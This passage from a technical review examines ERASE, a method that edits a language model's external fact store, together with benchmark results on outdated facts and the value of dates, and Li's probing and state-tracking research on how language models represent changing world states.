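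A model acting as judge gave the edited articles the lowest possible score for coherence, 1 out of 5. Gupta and colleagues explain that an article about one king's coronation stops making sense once it also reports another's. ERASE avoids this by storing separate sentences. But Gupta and colleagues did not run ERASE, so their results don't show which approach answers more questions.

### An independent test of ERASE

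The most direct outside evidence on ERASE comes from StaleBench. Murshed took facts from Wikidata that had changed between 2010 and 2020, turned them into one-sentence statements and fed these to each system in chronological order. For example, a system might be told that a cyclist rides for one team and later that he rides for another. The test of ERASE used 150 facts and 329 statements. Either Qwen2.5-14B or the larger GLM-4.6 made the edits, and Qwen then used the five highest-ranked entries from the search to answer a question about the current state of each fact.

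In one run, every statement used its subject's full name. In the other, most statements after the first used a shorter name if there was one, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Store | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 57.3 | 42.7 |
| ERASE, edited by Qwen2.5-14B | 86.7 | 80.7 |
| ERASE, edited by GLM-4.6 | 98.0 | 81.3 |
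| Name matching, no language model | 100.0 | 92.0 |
| Perfect matching of statements to facts | 100.0 | 95.3 |

With full names and the larger model, ERASE got all but three questions right, the best result of the four memory systems in the test. Qwen did less well, probably because it deleted too much. The statements contained 179 changes, but Qwen made 147 deletions and 88 rewrites, some of which affected facts about people the new statement did not mention. The search could no longer find any version of 20 of the 150 facts, which probably explains most of Qwen's 20 wrong answers. GLM made 135 deletions and 56 rewrites and lost only two facts.

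The short names removed nearly all of the larger model's advantage. A new statement about "Ebrard" often failed to retrieve the older one about "Marcelo Ebrard", so GLM couldn't correct it, and its deletions fell from 135 to 79. This suggests that a better editing model alone won't solve the problem, which also topped Li and colleagues' list of errors.

Simple name matching, which edits without a language model, did better than ERASE in both runs. It had an unfair advantage, because Murshed gave it a list of everyone the questions would ask about. It also could not have worked out that a new job changes someone's salary, but StaleBench has no such cases. Each change comes with a sentence that gives the new value, so the results cover only the easiest kind of update.

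Murshed's version of ERASE also differs from the original. It looks at the five nearest facts instead of all those above a similarity threshold, and it uses a smaller embedding model. It decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete each fact in a single call to the language model, whereas the original labels and rewrites facts in separate passes. The biggest difference is that Murshed's version deletes facts and keeps no record of when they were true. The original would have kept many of the facts Qwen mistakenly deleted in the store, labelled as false, so the model could still have seen them and someone could have restored them. The loss of 13.3% of the facts therefore applies to Murshed's version, and the original might have lost fewer.

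Keeping outdated facts also carries a risk, because a search can return them as if they were current. Graphiti, another system in the test, marks old entries as invalid instead of deleting them. With Qwen it did so 157 times, close to the number of real changes, but its default search ignored the marks, and only 59.3% of the answers were correct. When Murshed ranked the valid entries first, the figure rose to 89.3%, slightly above ERASE with the same model. Adding such a ranking to ERASE would be a simple precaution.

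### Keeping everything and showing the dates

A simpler remedy than editing is to keep every statement and show the model its date. Murshed measured this on the full test set of 468 facts. Qwen answered 55.8% of the questions correctly with an unedited store and no dates, and 95.9% with the year printed beside each statement. GLM improved from 61.1% to 95.7%. Perfect editing gave Qwen 98.5%, so dates alone gave it most of the improvement that perfect editing did, without any model calls when statements arrive.

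Another comparison shows how much the dates matter. Murshed built two stores, one of which also kept old versions of statements. For each question, the search ranked the same statement first in both stores, and that statement was nearly always correct, but old versions filled some of the lower places in the second store's results. Without dates, Qwen scored 98.3% with the store that had no old versions and 32.7% with the one that did, partly because it tended to follow whichever statement came last. With dates, it scored 98.3% with both.

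These results make the original comparison between ERASE and plain RAG harder to interpret. ERASE's prompt shows dates after every fact. Li and colleagues say that the full-context system received dated text, but not whether plain RAG's passages had dates. ERASE's prompt refers to "statements/passages", so plain RAG may have used the same format. If its passages had no dates, some of ERASE's lead may have come from showing dates rather than editing. The comparison with Fact-RAG is probably safer because that system shares ERASE's extraction step, but Li and colleagues don't fully describe its prompt either.

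Dates won't always work this well. In the Wikipedia test by Ouyang and colleagues, every passage had a date, and outdated passages still did a lot of harm. StaleBench is easier because its statements are short and similar in form, so the model only has to compare years. Most of its facts also changed only once, so the old and new versions usually both fit among the five entries given to the model. If a fact had changed twenty times, the current version might not be among those five.

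Some systems also lack usable dates. Mem0, another memory system that Murshed tested, doesn't return the date when a fact became valid. In other systems the dates may be wrong, for example after a faulty import. When Murshed shuffled the dates, a method that retrieved the newest statement about a person put the current fact first only 49.1% of the time, down from 98.9%. Methods that overwrite old entries were unaffected, but they depend on statements arriving in the right order. When the latest version of a quarter of the facts arrived before the version it replaced, one such method's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 72.9%. Overwriting an entry only if the new statement had a later date prevented the loss.

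ERASE also seems vulnerable to documents that arrive out of order. Its labelling prompt gives the model the new document's date but not the stored fact's, and describes the fact only as previously true. If an old article arrived late, the model would probably treat it as new information and overturn a more recent fact. ERASE already stores each fact's history, so adding it to the prompt would be an easy fix.

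Dates are least useful when a change is only implied. After Katie changes jobs, the latest dated sentence about her salary still gives the old figure. The model would have to notice the job change and infer that the salary no longer holds. Editing stored facts when new text arrives could help most in such cases, but ERASE showed no clear benefit in them.

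## How ERASE relates to Li's research on world states inside language models

To revise Katie's salary after she changes jobs, a model has to infer a consequence that isn't stated in the new text. Three years before ERASE, Li began studying whether language models do this internally. She looked at their activations, the numbers a model computes anew for each text it reads, while its weights stay the same. If those activations represent the current situation, the model has something like a temporary knowledge base.

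### Reading a situation out of a model

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for such descriptions in BART and T5, two small models from 2019. Researchers disagreed at the time about whether a model trained only on text could represent anything beyond which words tend to occur together. In one of the study's examples, a chest contains a key, and the text continues "You pick up the key". The reader has to infer that the chest is now empty, and the story would be incoherent if someone then took an apple out of it.

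Li and colleagues borrowed the idea of an information state from linguistics. An information state labels each statement about the world true, false or unknown, based on what a reader can conclude from the text so far. Each new sentence can change these labels, even for statements about things it doesn't mention.

To find out whether activations contain these labels, they trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts a fact about the situation. For the statement that the chest is open, the probe receives a vector h, averaged over the words that mention the chest, and a vector p, which the same model computes from the statement. It computes a score pᵀWh + b for each of the three labels and picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts only W and b, leaving the language model unchanged. In a recorded talk, *Language Models as World Models*,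 Andreas (2024) explained that the probe has to be this simple because a large network could learn to work out the situation from the text by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the language model.

Li and colleagues used two tasks. In Alchemy, people wrote instructions for draining, pouring and mixing beakers of coloured liquid. The text begins with the contents of every beaker, and the probe has to recover the final contents from the activations for that opening description. These activations can reflect later events because BART and T5 process the whole input before producing them. TextWorld is a text adventure in which a player walks through rooms, opens containers and moves objects. They fine-tuned the models to continue such texts but never showed them the underlying states.

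The table gives the percentage of objects, and of whole situations, for which the probe got every fact right.

| Source of the prediction | Alchemy, objects | Alchemy, situations | TextWorld, objects | TextWorld, situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
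| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guessing the most common state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The scores for objects are inflated because most objects never change, as Andreas also said in his talk. An error analysis of BART on Alchemy is more informative. The probe misidentified the contents of 13.3% of the beakers that had not changed and 44.6% of those that had. It therefore got about 55% of the changed beakers right, whereas assuming that nothing changed would get none of them right. Its error rate also rose from 11.3% after one action to 33.4% after four. In 36.8% of its mistakes, it gave the beaker's original contents, which is the same kind of error as returning a stale fact.

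Some of these mistakes may come from the probe rather than BART. When Li and colleagues trained a full BART decoder on the same activations, it recovered 53.5% of whole situations in Alchemy, compared with 7.6% for the simple probe. A decoder of that size could do some of the reasoning itself, but it recovered no whole situations when the activations came from a network with random weights. BART's activations therefore probably contain more information about the beakers than a simple probe can extract.

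A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues altered the activations and watched what the model wrote. They took two texts with the same starting contents, in which someone ends by draining a different beaker. They then copied the second text's activations for its drained beaker into the activations from the first text. The mixture should describe a situation in which both beakers are empty, although no real text had produced it. The model should then avoid instructions that use either beaker.

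T5 did so in 75.4% of its continuations, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% when using the unaltered activations of the two texts. BART did so in 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. This is the study's best evidence because it shows that the models use the information when they write. However, it covers only a few beakers and instructions built from a template, and it doesn't show whether a model's incoherent sentences come from a wrong internal state or from poor use of a correct one.

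### Writing the state down

In her 2023 master's thesis, *Measuring and Manipulating State Representations in Neural Language Models*, Li used that question to link the probing study to her next project. She argued that if a model infers the wrong state, training it on correct descriptions of the state should help. Li, Nye and Andreas developed two ways of doing this in *Language Modeling with Latent Situations* (2022), using the probing study's method for turning facts into sentences.

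With BART, they added a second decoder during training. It had to write out the current state from the same activations that the main decoder used to predict the next sentence, which pushed BART to include the state in those activations. With GPT-3, they changed only the prompt. The examples in the prompt included plain-English descriptions of the state, and GPT-3 wrote its own description before judging or continuing a text.

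Because people have to write these descriptions, Li and colleagues also had the models fill in missing ones. The training examples include the sentence that comes next, which helps narrow down the state. From several candidate descriptions, the procedure selects one that is likely given the earlier text and makes the next sentence likely.

BART's next actions in TextWorld made sense 79.4% of the time after ordinary training on 1,000 examples. With state descriptions for 500 of them and inferred descriptions for the rest, the figure rose to 83.4%, about the same as with 10,000 examples and no descriptions. On TRIP, a set of five-sentence stories that a model must judge as physically plausible or not, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 43.6%. The TextWorld gain is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance, while the TRIP gain is about twice its standard error.

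GPT-3 improved from 67.4% to 75.6% on TextWorld and from 59.5% to 67.1% on TRIP, though Li and colleagues could afford to run each test only once. When they compared prompts of equal length, a prompt with fewer examples and a written state for each scored 8.3 points higher on TextWorld and 10.2 points higher on TRIP than one that used the space for more examples.

Training on more facts did not always help. BART scored 78.0% when trained to write out everything true in the TextWorld game, slightly below its score with ordinary training. It scored 81.5% when trained to write out only the facts that the player knew and that could affect the next action. These differences are small too, but they suggest that the choice of facts matters.

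### How a model computes a changing state

The probing study found states in activations but did not show how a model gets from one state to the next. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas studied this with a puzzle in which a model reads a series of reorderings of three or five objects and gives the order after each one. For example, if the objects start as A B C D E, swapping the first and fourth gives D B C A E. Moving the third object to the end then gives D B A E C. The puzzle is relevant to other tracking tasks because many of them, such as evaluating logical formulas, can be converted into the version with five objects.

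Li and colleagues fine-tuned models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families on sequences of 100 reorderings of a row. They found no evidence that the models updated the row after every step, as a person probably would. Each model learned one of two other methods.

**The associative algorithm** combines neighbouring steps before working out the result. Four steps a₀a₁a₂a₃ have the same effect as (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃), so a model can merge steps into pairs in one layer, pairs into fours in the next, and so on. After l layers, the activations at a given step summarize the last 2ˡ steps, so seven layers can cover 100 steps. Most of the algorithm's intermediate results describe combined changes rather than the order of the objects at any moment.

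**The parity-associative algorithm** first determines whether the overall reordering amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps. The model can do this by counting the steps that amount to an odd number of swaps. In the example above, the first step is one swap and the second amounts to two, so the total is odd. This rules out half of the 120 possible orders of five objects. The model then finds the right one among the other 60 by combining steps much as in the associative algorithm.

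Part of the evidence comes from probes. The share of orders that a probe could read correctly rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as expected if each layer doubles the number of steps covered. Updating one step at a time would have produced a linear rise. A probe could also tell odd from even in the early layers of parity-type models, but only in the last layer, or not at all, in the others.

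The rest comes mainly from activation patching, which works much like the experiment with the mixed beakers. Li and colleagues changed the first step of a sequence and ran the model on it. At one layer, they then replaced the activations for an opening stretch of the sequence with those from the original. If the model's answer moved back to the original one, it was still using information from that stretch. The length of the stretch needed again grew exponentially with the depth of the layer. Both results fit the proposed algorithms, but Li and colleagues caution that a model's exact mechanism is probably more complicated.

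The method a model learns affects its reliability. Models without the parity shortcut generally did better on long sequences, though all of them failed abruptly once sequences reached a certain length, usually not much longer than those they were trained on. Changing only the order of the training data could change which method a model learned.

Li and colleagues leave open whether models use either method for situations described in ordinary language. According to MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), the team planned to test models that had not been fine-tuned this way on tasks such as following a story.

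Larger and newer models still have trouble with state tracking. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts these problems into four levels: variables never change, receive new values, receive values that depend on earlier ones, or change in any way a finite system allows. No pretrained model tested, including closed frontier models, robustly solved the third level. Many of the facts in ERASE's store belong to the second level (Katie's new salary, for example, doesn't depend on her old one), which weakens the result as an argument for an external store.

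### A state in sentences instead of activations

In *World Models, User Models, and Self Models in AI Systems*, the abstract of a talk at the University of Chicago, Li (2026) explained how her research fits together. She described work on how models represent and track the state of the world, on learning what users want, and on training models to explain their own computations accurately. Together, she wrote, these would let AI systems "maintain coherent and updateable beliefs". That would also describe the purpose of ERASE. The abstract doesn't mention ERASE, but abstracts leave out a great deal, so the omission doesn't mean that she considers it a separate project.

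The papers don't connect ERASE to Li's research on world states either. The ERASE paper cites neither the probing study nor *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, and the 2025 study of state tracking cites the probing study but not ERASE. The similarities below come from comparing the papers.

Both lines of work use texts that describe a changing world, and a good system has to track its current state. Some of the relations in the probing study's TextWorld statements, such as a key being in a chest, have the same form as CLARK's triples. The probing study and CLARK also both test consequences that the text doesn't state, such as the chest being empty or Bob having new coworkers.

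ERASE stores its state as sentences outside the model. The closest precedent is the GPT-3 experiment, in which the model also wrote the state in English and then relied on what it had written. GPT-3 wrote a new description for each text, but ERASE has to find and correct old ones.

ERASE stores facts as written sentences, which makes it easier to see where an error comes from. Li's thesis distinguished between inferring the wrong state and using a correct one badly. When the state is encoded in a model's activations, telling these apart requires a probe, which may itself be wrong. With ERASE, if the store contains the right sentence, the error came from the search or from the model's final answer.

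The earlier framework also has the "unknown" label that ERASE lacks. With it, ERASE could stop listing Olivia's old working hours as current without recording that they had changed.

The ERASE experiments don't test whether a model has an internal world state or updates it. They measure only answers, and a model could answer correctly by copying a sentence from its prompt, or have such a state and still answer wrongly because the search returned the wrong facts. ERASE depends on whatever ability the model has to work out consequences when it labels and rewrites facts, but the scores don't measure how it does this. To find out, researchers would have to probe the model's activations as it reads a new document beside an old fact, and check whether the activations already encode that the fact no longer holds before the model chooses a label.
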